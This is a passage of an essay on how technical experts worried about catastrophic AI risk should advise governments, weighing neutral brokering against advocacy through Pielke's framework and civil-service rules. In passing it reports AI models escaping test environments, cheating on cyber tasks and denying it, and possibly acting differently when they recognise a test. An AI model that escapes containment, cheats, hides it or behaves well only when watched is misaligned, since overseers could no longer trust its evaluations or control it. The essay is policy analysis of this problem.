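# Neutral adviser or advocate: how technical experts worried about catastrophic AI risk should advise government

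## Who advises government on AI risk, and what neutrality would ask of them

Governments that want to regulate advanced AI, or defend against it, depend on technical experts to tell them what it can do. Some of these experts took up the work partly because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control. We call them "safety-motivated experts" and the chance of such an outcome "catastrophic risk". They have to decide, sometimes in the middle of a conversation, whether to describe a government's options neutrally or argue for the measures they believe in. Scientists who advise on climate, epidemics and nuclear power have disagreed about the same choice for decades.

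Imagine an evaluator at a government testing institute, whose job is to put AI companies' new models through difficult tasks before the public gets them. In the latest round a model got out of its sealed test environment in four runs out of fifty. The evaluator privately expects AI development to end in disaster. A minister who has read the one-page summary asks what the result means. The evaluator could do any of four things:

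- Report the finding. The model escaped in four runs of fifty, the previous model never did, the test environment was weaker than the ones companies use, and nobody knows how the rate would change outside the laboratory.
- Set out options. The government could wait, ask the company for its own results, pay for a larger test, or seek a legal power to delay the release. Each has a cost, and each has people who would object to it.
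- Recommend one of them: "I would seek the power to delay." A recommendation in this sense is advice to the person deciding, given inside the advisory process.
- Campaign for it, by writing newspaper articles, lobbying members of parliament or signing open letters, so that refusing becomes politically harder.

In conversation, findings, options and recommendations get mixed together. If an evaluator calls a result "alarming", the minister hears a finding and also a hint about what to do. A list of options that leaves out waiting for more evidence is close to a recommendation, though it doesn't look like one.

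### The letter of November 2026

Something close to the imagined meeting took place in Britain. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs what the two directors of the government's AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell, had written to him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement, had come a lot closer in recent months.

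Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, then called for international agreement on four guardrails. Under these guardrails, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is used for good and stays out of the wrong hands.

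The sentences that Burnham quoted give a judgement and its uncertainty, while the guardrails are attributed to the Prime Minister. Advice and policy therefore appear separate, but the directors' conclusion was about what could happen "on the current course", a phrase that readily suggests changing course. Any truthful letter on the subject would probably have the same effect.

Seven weeks earlier, the AI Security Institute had come closer to advocacy. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described the technical practices "most urgently needed" at the leading AI companies, and added that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements". An engineer could take this as technical advice, but a minister drafting a bill could take it as a list of what to include.

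Other bodies have kept the acts further apart. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, presents options and recommendations separately. An early chapter covers five approaches to regulating digital risks. The report then goes through ten gaps in Britain's present arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models, and ends with its recommendations. The committee's members are politicians, so nobody objects to their recommending things. On the day they published, 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, issued a public statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A statement of that kind is campaigning, since it names an opponent, in this case one of the leading AI developers, and addresses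 the public directly, bypassing officials.

### The two testing institutes

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in early 2025. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the government's science department. It tests models, researches ways to reduce their risks, and says it also wants "to shape global policymaking". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute, the second such refusal by Anthropic in a month.

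The American counterpart, CAISI, dates from the same month. On 1 November 2023 the US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency (Brookings, *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, 2025). A year later the institute published its first pre-release evaluation of a model, reporting that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with publicly known tricks. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order telling the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*). The centre works through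 voluntary agreements with companies, which by June 2026 included Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and its officials now report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

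Both institutes have policy aims. The British one wants to influence policy worldwide, and the American one has a duty, in the words of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An evaluator who resolves to be neutral may therefore work for an organisation that isn't neutral, at least on some questions.

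### Who holds which post

Safety-motivated experts turn up in at least five kinds of post, and the posts differ in what they produce and who reads it.

Staff at a testing institute produce measurements, methods and guidance. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that all five leading models it had tested on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin recounts in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the American centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. Companies, officials and other testers read the institutes' work, and so does the public when it is published. The American centre has stopped publishing its safety reports.

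A career official turns such findings into choices for whichever party holds office, by drafting briefing notes, options papers and consultation documents. The official usually knows less about the models than the evaluator does, but far more about what a department can carry out.

Political appointees arrive and leave with a president or minister. They work to carry out the government's programme, so recommending policy is part of their job. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates American AI policy, held its first meeting in October 2026. It commissioned a report on AI risk and told one appointee, Emil Michael, to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

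An embedded fellow does staff work in a government or legislative office while an outside body pays the salary. The philosopher Rob Reich worked full time at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025, on loan from Stanford University. In a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) listed among his chief qualifications that he cost the government nothing. He said that foreigners tend to find the arrangement baffling and that he finds it rather strange himself. He described the institute as informing policymakers, not making rules, and said its staff always took pains to deny that it was "a safety certification agency". Yet he also hoped to use the post as a "kind of bully pulpit" to hurry AI researchers towards firmer professional standards. His cause was professional responsibility, and he did not present it as a campaign against catastrophe, but he still brought it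 to a body whose job was to inform.

The last kind of post is a seat on an expert panel. Members keep their outside jobs, meet for some months and sign a joint report, usually for a head of government or a minister. ABC News reports that President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from one such panel, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A panel member has less control over the wording than anyone else on this list, because colleagues have to agree to it.

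Donors close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good through reasoning and evidence, have paid for a good deal of AI safety research. Many EA members concluded that AI was among the gravest dangers facing humanity and went to work on it. The best known of these funders, Open Philanthropy, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell while Reich sat on GiveWell's board. Speaking to one AI safety organisation in 2025, he asked whether it had Open Philanthropy money and remarked that this was usually "a good bet". Plenty of safety-motivated experts have no tie to EA, but a minister may reasonably wonder whether an adviser's fears come from test results or from the adviser's social circle, and the adviser may find that hard to answer.

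### What neutrality would ask

A neutral evaluator can have an opinion, but gives the minister the same account of the four escapes, with the same caveats, that a colleague who thought the danger overblown would give. If the minister wants options, the evaluator describes each one in terms its supporters would accept, including those the evaluator thinks reckless, without recommending any. The political scientist Roger Pielke calls an adviser who clarifies or widens the range of choice an honest broker, and one who argues for a single option an issue advocate.

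Much also depends on what the questioner wants to know. Someone who asks "What does this mean?" might want the test explained, but a minister might be asking whether to worry. In that case, an evaluator who gives only the escape rate is accurate but not much help.

### Why it is harder for AI

All of this also applies to advisers on flood defences. AI differs partly in the size of the claimed stakes. In September 2026 a group of AI pioneers and company executives warned that the time for action could run out once AI starts to improve itself, Olson reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026). If they are right, an evaluator who lets a minister leave reassured has helped a government make one of its worst possible mistakes. Many people think that is reason enough to drop neutrality, but an evaluator who was wrong about the danger would feel the same duty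 to speak.

Experts disagree widely about the danger. In a March 2025 commentary on the US institute, Brookings called existential risk from AI "speculative and distracting" and asked Congress to staff the institute with nonpartisan technical experts. A reader who shares both opinions would see the worried evaluator as the problem that nonpartisan staffing should solve. The dispute has since shifted, though it continues. In November 2026, the Commons committee could point to AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and a government institute now tells a prime minister that loss of control is a real but highly uncertain possibility.

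A test measures a model that exists, but ministers mostly want to know about models two generations ahead, which nobody has built. NIST's description of the American centre directs it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which gives its staff little guidance on what to say about a danger that nobody can demonstrate yet. Some insiders think even tests of existing models are becoming less informative. A researcher who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models now understand their situation so well that testers can hardly ever observe them when they think they are unwatched. If so, the forty-six quiet runs in the imagined test could mean that the model had no tendency to escape or that it knew someone was watching. The researcher also argues that pacing AI development more carefully won't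 be enough, so an evaluator who passes the point about testing on to a minister has to decide how much of that argument to include.

The people who know these models best work at a few companies, and those who have worked there are seldom indifferent to the risks. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in the days that followed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with recruiting top technical talent into government for less than the private sector pays. People who accept a pay cut to test dangerous models probably care about the results, and a government that turned away everyone with strong views would lose much of the expertise it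 wants to hire.

The minister hears from the heads of AI companies as well as from the evaluator. In the days around his committee appearance, Burnham phoned or arranged to phone the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He asked the first two how worried they were and what governments should do. The company heads were free to recommend whatever they liked, and they also decide which models the institute gets to test.

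## The roles an expert adviser can take

Much of the writing on how scientists should advise governments starts from Roger Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007). Pielke describes four roles an expert can play, warns against a fifth, and offers a rule for choosing among them. The rule gives no single answer for AI, because people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about what kind of disagreement it is.

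### Two questions and four roles

Pielke argues that an adviser's role depends on how the adviser would answer two questions. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, describes both questions in a critical review of his book for American Scientist (2008).

Pielke considers two views of how democracy works. In the first, which he takes from James Madison, the fourth US president, politics is a contest between interest groups, and scientists join in like everyone else, using their knowledge to support the side they prefer. The second comes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought the public could choose well only if somebody first gave it clear alternatives. On this view, experts help define the choice and let others make it.

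The other question is how science relates to decisions. In the "linear model", researchers establish the facts and the right policy follows from them. In the "stakeholder model", the people who will use the knowledge help decide what researchers study, and nobody assumes the results are free of values.

Combining the answers gives four roles:

| | Experts are one interest among many (Madison) | Experts clarify the choice for others (Schattschneider) |
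|---|---|---|
| Facts first, then policy (linear model) | Pure scientist | Science arbiter |
| Facts and policy develop together (stakeholder model) | Issue advocate | Honest broker |

Pielke illustrates the four roles with a visitor who wants to know where to eat. A pure scientist hands over research on nutrition. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, says which vegan restaurant is closest if the visitor asks. An issue advocate steers the visitor towards a favourite restaurant, or towards a particular cuisine, such as Thai. An honest broker provides information for comparing all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose.

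In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist for long, because whoever pays for research expects it to be useful. Science arbiters are common, and in a University of Colorado Boulder podcast (2023) he gives the example of committees that approve vaccines. Honest brokers do more than arbiters because they also try to understand the decision-maker's problem, and they sometimes come up with an option nobody had considered. Pielke compares them to travel websites, which show flights from every airline, whereas an airline's site shows only its own.

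He doesn't think advocacy is disreputable. He writes that democracies need it and that scientists are citizens. But he complains that nearly everyone drifts into it, so a minister who wants to know the full range of choices has trouble finding anyone to ask.

### Stealth advocacy

Pielke does condemn the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or a science arbiter. Pielke (2006), in *When Scientists Politicize Science*, credits the phrase to Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency. A review on the law blog Jurisdynamics, *The Brokers of Science in Environmental Policy* (2007), distinguishes two forms. In the first, advocates present themselves as neutral scientists. In the second, politicians decide on other grounds but cite the scientists' findings as their reason, and the scientists may have no agenda.

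One of Pielke's examples is Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005 and during that time helped draft a conservative agenda for laws on cloning and stem cells. Kass said the two activities were separate, but Pielke thought he had turned his position as chair of an expert committee into a political resource. Pielke made the same complaint about Rajendra Pachauri, who called for support of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, while chairing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Both men stated their opinions openly, so "stealth" seems a slightly odd word for what they did, but they left it unclear whether they were speaking for themselves or for the body they led. The same doubt would arise if the director of an AI testing institute signed an open letter.

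Pielke thinks that telling scientists to stick to the facts makes stealth advocacy more likely. A minister needs to know what a finding implies for action, and if the scientists won't discuss that, the minister will ask a lobbyist. People who want different policies then fight over the findings, since only the findings count as respectable evidence. Pielke would rather have scientists discuss policy openly and cover several options.

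He separates what a result means from what it signifies. The IPCC, for example, had projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. An expert explains what this means by saying where the estimates come from, how the panel defined a global average and how confident it was. To explain what it signifies, the expert goes through the possible policies and says how each would fare if the projection were right. The evaluator can explain both the meaning and the significance of the four escapes to the minister without recommending anything.

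### Tornadoes and abortion

Pielke's rule for choosing a role comes from a thought experiment. Fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming and have to decide whether to shelter in the basement. They all want to survive, so they need information about where the tornado is, how fast it is moving, and how strong it is. Then the same fifty people have to decide whether their community should permit abortion. Information is relevant to that decision too, but no discovery would bring the two sides together.

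Pielke (2007) argues in the chapter *Values* that an adviser's role should depend on whether people share the relevant values and whether uncertainty is low. If both are true, the adviser should supply facts, as a pure scientist or an arbiter. If either is false, facts won't settle the matter. An adviser who wants to narrow the choice should then do so openly as an issue advocate, and one who doesn't should act as a broker.

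Experts often misjudge which situation they are in. Pannell (2007), in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, calls climate change the obvious case of scientists acting as if a tornado were coming while their audience argues about values. He adds that in such disputes people use information to justify decisions they have already made.

Pielke's evidence comes largely from the controversy over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book by the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg. The book argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners said, and many scientists attacked it. Lomborg and his critics disagreed about the science of forests but agreed on forest policy. They largely agreed about climate science but took opposite sides on the Kyoto Protocol. Two cases from one controversy can't establish how often such mismatches occur, but they are enough to refute the idea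 that agreement on facts is necessary or sufficient for agreement on policy.

### Is AI risk a tornado?

Safety-motivated experts may see AI as the clearest case yet of a threat that, like a tornado, everyone wants to avoid, since nobody wants mass death or a permanent loss of control. They may therefore think the only questions left are how likely those outcomes are and what would prevent them.

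Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, analyses scientific advice with a decision table. The rows are options, the columns are ways the world might turn out, and each cell holds a consequence. Experts assign probabilities to the columns, and somebody assigns a value to each consequence. The best option is the one with the highest average value, weighted by probability.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to test a new AI model and hold it back if it fails. Let *p* be the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe if the company released it untested, and *q* the probability that a test would reveal the danger in time. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe and *c* the cost of testing, including the good the model would have done during the delay. Testing is worthwhile when

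*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

If *q* is one half, someone who puts *p* at one in ten should want the test if a catastrophe would be more than 20 times as bad as the delay. For someone who puts *p* at one in a million, it would have to be more than two million times as bad.

People who see the dispute as factual think it is about *p* and *q*. Under Pielke's rule, they still can't act as tornado forecasters, because that role also requires low uncertainty. The two directors who wrote to the British Prime Minister said they were highly uncertain, and nobody can measure *p* for a model that doesn't exist yet. An arbiter can answer narrower questions, such as whether a given model can find a particular kind of software flaw. If tests improved enough, an arbiter could answer more questions on the subject.

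Other people think the dispute is mainly about values, which enter through *L* and *c*. On this view, people disagree about how bad it is to delay a medicine that would have saved lives next year, whether the loss of all future generations counts or only the deaths of people now alive, and how much danger a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Two ministers could accept the same *p* and *q* and still decide differently. More test results wouldn't help them much, and each would probably quote whichever results suited the decision they had already made.

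Most real disputes seem to involve both evidence and priorities. When Brookings called existential risk from AI "speculative and distracting" in 2025, "speculative" was a judgement about the evidence, while "distracting" implied that other harms deserve more attention. An evaluator who responds only by producing better evidence answers the first criticism but not the second.

On any of these views, Pielke's scheme therefore groups catastrophic risk with abortion, at least for now. That category is broad, covering three of the four ways his two conditions can combine. It includes disputes between people who want the same thing but can't agree on the odds. Such disputes have little in common with the one over abortion, and more research might resolve them. People may also agree on a measure before they agree on the risk. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about ordinary cyberattacks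 can both want models tested, much as Lomborg and the critics could agree about forests.

The rule permits an alarmed expert to advocate openly, but it doesn't settle whether advocating is better than brokering. According to Pielke, brokers are unnecessary where advocates together cover the whole range of choices, and most useful where politics is gridlocked or the subject demands very specialised knowledge. He also thinks that advocacy by scientists does little harm where the options are well known and the sides fixed, as with abortion, and more harm where the options are still poorly formed and opinions could change. AI policy looks much more like the second situation. It has plenty of advocates, from company heads to campaigning non-profits, but few of them could tell a minister what a release test would miss. Pielke's reasoning favours brokering for an adviser who has that knowledge and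 whose minister has few other sources of it.

### One question in five roles

Suppose the minister now asks the evaluator, "Should powerful models be tested before release?"

In the role of pure scientist, the evaluator sends the minister the paper on the escape test, which describes the method and the four escapes but makes no recommendation about the law. The minister's staff will find someone else to explain why the paper matters.

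A science arbiter would first ask for a question that evidence can answer, such as whether outside tests find dangers that companies miss. The arbiter would then reply that they sometimes do, but that a clean result wouldn't show that a model is safe, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If asked again whether the law should require testing, the arbiter would decline to say. The climate scientist Susan Solomon, who co-chaired part of the IPCC's 2007 report, took this position when asked what the findings implied for policy. Alvarez's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* quotes her as calling it "a societal choice".

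An issue advocate answers the question the minister asked: "Yes, Parliament should let us hold back any powerful model until we've tested it. I think the danger is grave, and I would accept months of delay." Another expert with the same test results might argue just as openly that compulsory tests would delay useful products and find few problems.

The honest broker's answer is the longest:

"It depends what you want the tests to do. You could leave them voluntary, which is quick and keeps the companies friendly, but they can refuse. You could make companies test their own models and publish the results, which needs few government resources but relies on their honesty. You could require them to give us access without letting us stop a release. You would then know about a danger but might have to watch the release go ahead. Or you could take the power to delay a release. That protects you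 most if our tests are good, but the public loses out whenever we hold back a harmless model. Some people would instead make companies pay for any damage they cause, though that won't help much if the damage is too large for anyone to pay for. You asked about testing before release, but a company can use a model internally for months before then, so you may want to think about testing earlier."

The last suggestion is an example of the broker adding a choice that the question had left out.

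A stealth advocate might say, "The science shows that models must be tested before release," but experiments can't show what anyone must do. The same evaluator could be subtler and report the four escapes without mentioning that the test environment was weaker than the ones companies use. Opponents of regulation can do it too, by saying that compulsory testing has no scientific basis when they mean that it isn't worth the money. In the other form of stealth advocacy, the evaluator reports everything correctly, but a minister who wants to delay a foreign company's model for commercial reasons tells Parliament that the test results left no choice.

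The open advocate and the stealth advocate want the same law. The minister can discount the open advocate's opinion, but has no reason to discount the stealth advocate's if he or she mistakes it for a finding.

### Who writes the list of options

The broker in the example offered six possibilities and left out others, such as banning the most powerful models or abolishing the testing institute, so someone had to decide which were worth mentioning. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". *Cartography of policy paths* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) quotes this line in its discussion of how assessments become biased. Schattschneider's remark is awkward for Pielke, who based the honest broker's role on Schattschneider's view of democracy.

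A forecast can wrongly exclude an option before anyone lists the options. Roussos imagines officials planning a replacement for the Thames Barrier, the gates that protect London from floods. They ask scientists how far the sea might rise. If the scientists expect less than 70 centimetres, the officials consider one design, and if more is possible, they also consider a taller, more expensive one. A scientist who left the higher range out of the forecast would remove the taller barrier from the discussion, even without mentioning barriers.

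The same thing could happen with AI. If an adviser's table has no column for a model escaping human control, a power to delay releases looks burdensome and of little benefit, and a sensible official will drop it, whereas with that column included it may look like the best option on the list. Deciding whether a possibility is serious enough to include is partly a scientific judgement, but it is also where an adviser's private fears or scepticism can most influence the advice without anyone noticing.

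Pielke never claimed that advisers could keep values out of their work, and in 2006 he quoted with approval Jasanoff's conclusion that nobody can restrict scientific advice to purely technical matters. His case for brokering can still hold, since a minister who sees several options with their pros and cons usually has more freedom to choose than one who sees a single recommendation. But it doesn't hold in every case, because a slanted list looks neutral and may mislead a minister more than a frank recommendation would.

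Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose a more demanding procedure, with large international assessments in mind. Edenhofer helped lead the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions. They reject the usual arrangement, where politicians set the goals and experts find the means, because the consequences of the means can give people reason to change the goals. In their example, a government taxes carbon to limit warming to 2 °C. The tax leads to a boom in fuel crops, which take land from food production, and clearing that land releases more greenhouse gases. The government then has to add food security to its goals, and may even reconsider the 2 °C target.

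Under one proposal, researchers map whole "pathways", each made up of a goal, the means of reaching it and the side effects. Politicians and affected groups help choose which pathways to study, so that the researchers don't control the list alone. The politicians are responsible for negotiating a compromise, and they decide after a public debate. Researchers later check what happened.

For AI, it matters a good deal that examining the means can change the goal. Suppose a minister's goal is to keep dangerous models from the public, and the means is a test before release. Companies might respond by keeping their strongest models for internal use, where no outside tester sees them. If the minister also worries about AI that builds its own successor inside a company, the goal has to change from safe release to safe development, and the test has to come earlier. An adviser who took the first goal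 as given would not have raised this.

The procedure is slow, though. Large environmental assessments take hundreds of researchers several years, while AI companies release new models every few months. A minister who must decide next week will get, at best, a few pathways worked out by a few officials.

### Advisers with a stake

*Devaluing Science*, The New Atlantis' review of Pielke's book, describes the broker as having "no stake or stated interest in the outcome". By that standard, experts who took the job because they fear a catastrophe can't be brokers, since they have an interest in the outcome. The same is true of colleagues who hope to work for an AI company afterwards.

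Bruce Smith, in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), doubts that anyone meets the honest broker standard, and compares such an adviser to a unicorn. Pielke more or less agrees about individuals, because people have biases, nobody knows everything relevant to a policy, and one person can rarely see an issue from every side. He recommends committees instead, preferably official ones with good connections to policymakers, and a government might well give the job to an expert panel. Smith responds that Pielke accuses even the IPCC, a very broad committee, of stealth advocacy.

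At a conference in Washington in 2003, Smith asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they turned to most often for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They said that lobbyists answer quickly and present both sides fairly, because one who gave false information would be ruined. This is only an anecdote, and it concerns people who deal with one another year after year. Still, it suggests that an adviser with an interest in the outcome can give balanced advice, provided that the listener knows about the interest and the adviser has a reputation to lose.

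The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that no analyst has the time, information or detachment to work out what is in the public interest, and that analysts should stop pretending to. Dotson's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (2022) sets his alternative, the "thoughtful partisan", beside Pielke's roles. Thoughtful partisans admit which interests and values guide their work, and they don't falsify or hide data. Unlike issue advocates, they look for steps that people with opposed interests could accept, even if the result falls short of what the partisans themselves want. Lindblom called the process by which opponents reach such arrangements "mutual adjustment".

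Dotson's best example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. Companies in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals, and the institute's scientists help them find safer, affordable substitutes. The scientists plainly want fewer toxic chemicals, but they don't first have to win an argument about how dangerous each one is, and firms that might have fought them became customers for safer products.

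An evaluator who wanted compulsory testing could work in the same way. The evaluator might develop a test that takes two days instead of three weeks, and help companies run it before they finish a model, rather than press for a law. This lowers *c* in the formula above, so people with a much lower estimate of *p* could agree to testing.

Pielke would have little objection. In one of his own examples, chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals once common in refrigerators, were damaging the ozone layer. While some scientists argued over regulation, others invented substitutes, which helped to win industry's support. He would presumably count the inventors as brokers, because they added an option and he insists that his framework has no roles beyond those he lists. He and Lindblom would still disagree about candour, since Lindblom wanted analysts to declare a side and a broker tries to be equally useful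 to every side.

Thoughtful partisanship has weaknesses when the risk is catastrophic. Dotson concedes that it tends to produce small steps, and an expert who expects AI to build its own successors soon may think there is no time for them. It also works best when every side has capable partisans. AI companies can afford to hire many, but most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe don't know that anyone is negotiating.

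### Where science stops

All of Pielke's roles require an adviser to know roughly where science ends and policy begins, and Jasanoff's research is the main reason to doubt that advisers can know this. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of American regulators, she describes scientists whom the Environmental Protection Agency asked to judge whether a pesticide was safe. As Roussos recounts it, the scientists knew what the agency would do with their answer, and they wondered what farmers would use instead and whether a ban would set a precedent for other chemicals. Although their official task was to answer a factual question, they ended up acting as policy analysts. Jasanoff called such work a hybrid of scientific reasoning and political judgement.

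In her review for American Scientist, she adds that the line moves. People once treated burning carbon as a matter of lifestyle, and climate research turned it into something governments regulate. Pielke's rule assumes that an adviser can tell whether a dispute resembles a tornado or abortion, but advisers help decide which it will resemble. Each time a testing institute adds loss of control to its standard tests, it makes the danger look a bit more like something experts measure and less like something people argue about. The evaluators who design such a test may not think of it as a political act, and it would be strange to forbid the work for being political.

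Jasanoff also disputes that advisers always help by widening the choice. In 1984 a British committee chaired by Mary Warnock proposed allowing scientists to experiment on human embryos only up to the fourteenth day. This narrowed the options to one, and it is thought to have calmed a bitter argument. The committee had been officially commissioned to make proposals, so its role was closer to open advocacy than to that of an arbiter who exceeds the brief. Still, the case shows that a divided public can need a narrow recommendation from a body with the authority to make one. A likely counterpart in AI is the question of how capable a model must be before testing is required. Science can't determine the exact threshold, and giving an official nine possible thresholds may be no more helpful than giving none.

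She would have experts broker the science itself by setting out the competing interpretations of the evidence and the limits of each, "in a spirit of professional humility". For the four escapes, they would tell the minister that some colleagues see a growing ability to evade control while others blame a badly built test, and explain what further test would distinguish the two. How much evidence an evaluator should want before siding with one interpretation is a question of inductive risk, meaning the consequences of being wrong in either direction.

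Perhaps advisers shouldn't think in terms of separate roles, since the line between science and policy is so hard to find. The climate scientist Simon Donner pictures a continuum from science to advocacy. In *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy*, he explains that as scientists move towards advocacy, their judgements depend more on their own view of the world, carry more uncertainty and put their professional standing at greater risk. The evaluator's statements to the minister fit this continuum rather well. "Four escapes in fifty" is near the science end, "an alarming result" is further along, and "you should delay the release" is much closer to advocacy.

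The honest broker, who talks about policy at length without pushing for any of it, has no obvious place on the continuum. The continuum measures how much of a judgement is personal, whereas Pielke asks whether the adviser is narrowing somebody else's choice. An evaluator needs to watch both, because an evaluator who recommends a delay could have nearly objective grounds for it, while one who offers a long list of options could be guessing at the cost of each.

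Donner thinks a scientist's position on the continuum is wrong only if other people assigned it or the scientist adopted it without careful reflection. This makes sense for a university scientist deciding whether to write for a newspaper. But government employers routinely assign these positions, and an evaluator who decides after careful reflection to campaign may not be allowed to do so while in the job.

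## What each kind of post permits

An evaluator's job may forbid campaigning for compulsory testing. American rules mostly restrict money and electioneering, so an American official can often argue for a new law outside work. British rules keep civil servants out of public controversy, though they routinely make recommendations to ministers in private.

### Elections and lobbying in the United States

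The Hatch Act covers federal employees' activity directed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan group or a candidate for partisan office, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Federal Employee Hatch Act Information*. Asking for a law on AI testing isn't covered, even if one party likes the idea more.

Employees may not campaign while on duty or in a federal building, may not use their titles when campaigning, and may almost never ask for donations. In their own time, most of them can work for a candidate. Staff of the intelligence agencies and career members of the Senior Executive Service (the top tier of the civil service) can give a candidate money and say whom they support, but they can't campaign. So a junior evaluator at CAISI could spend Saturday knocking on doors for a candidate who promised compulsory testing, but a career senior executive there could not. An employee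 who breaks the Act can be fired and banned from federal employment for up to five years.

A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 1913, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, restricts lobbying at public expense. Nobody may use money appropriated by Congress, "directly or indirectly", for a letter, a telephone call or any personal service meant to influence a member of Congress, or an official of any government, on a law or policy. Read literally, it could apply to an evaluator who spent a working afternoon trying to win over a senator's staff. The statute exempts replies to an official's request and requests made through proper official channels, so recommending something to one's own superiors is safe.

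The Justice Department has read the statute much more narrowly. Dellinger (1995), in *Anti-Lobbying Act Guidelines*, advised that employees could speak directly to members of Congress in support of the administration's positions, and could even use a public speech to ask citizens to contact Congress. They could not run a substantial "grass roots" campaign of letters and other private messages making the same request. By then the law was 76 years old, and prosecutors had never brought a criminal case under it. But Congress widened the text in 2002 to cover "policy" and officials of other governments, so the 1995 guidelines are now a less certain guide.

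CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose lawyers are more cautious. The department's one-page *Anti-Lobbying Restrictions* (2015) lets officials support administration positions in speeches and articles as long as they avoid the "magic words", which amount to "contact your representative or senator". The lawyers concede that the limits aren't entirely clear and advise officials not to test them.

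Both sets of guidance protect people who argue for the administration's position. Suppose the evaluator wants compulsory testing and the administration prefers voluntary agreements. At work, the evaluator can answer a senator's questions about the test or send a recommendation to superiors, but can't rely on the guidance to lobby for a different law. Section 1913 doesn't apply to lobbying the evaluator does at home without public money.

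### Publishing and speaking out

In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their duties. When they speak as citizens about a matter of public concern, courts weigh their interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. A government evaluator may therefore have more constitutional protection for a newspaper article on AI policy than for a blunt sentence in an official test report.

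Superiors also decide whether to publish the report. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that the American centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. Two months later Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department that the centre was refusing to publish findings about Chinese models.

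An evaluator who believes the public needs to see such results has some lawful ways to disclose them. Federal law protects employees' right to give information to Congress. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures that an employee reasonably believes show a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A forecast about models nobody has built probably isn't specific enough, but a concealed escape from a test environment might be. The results may also contain a company's confidential data, and officials who disclose such data without authority commit a crime.

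### Shares and former employers

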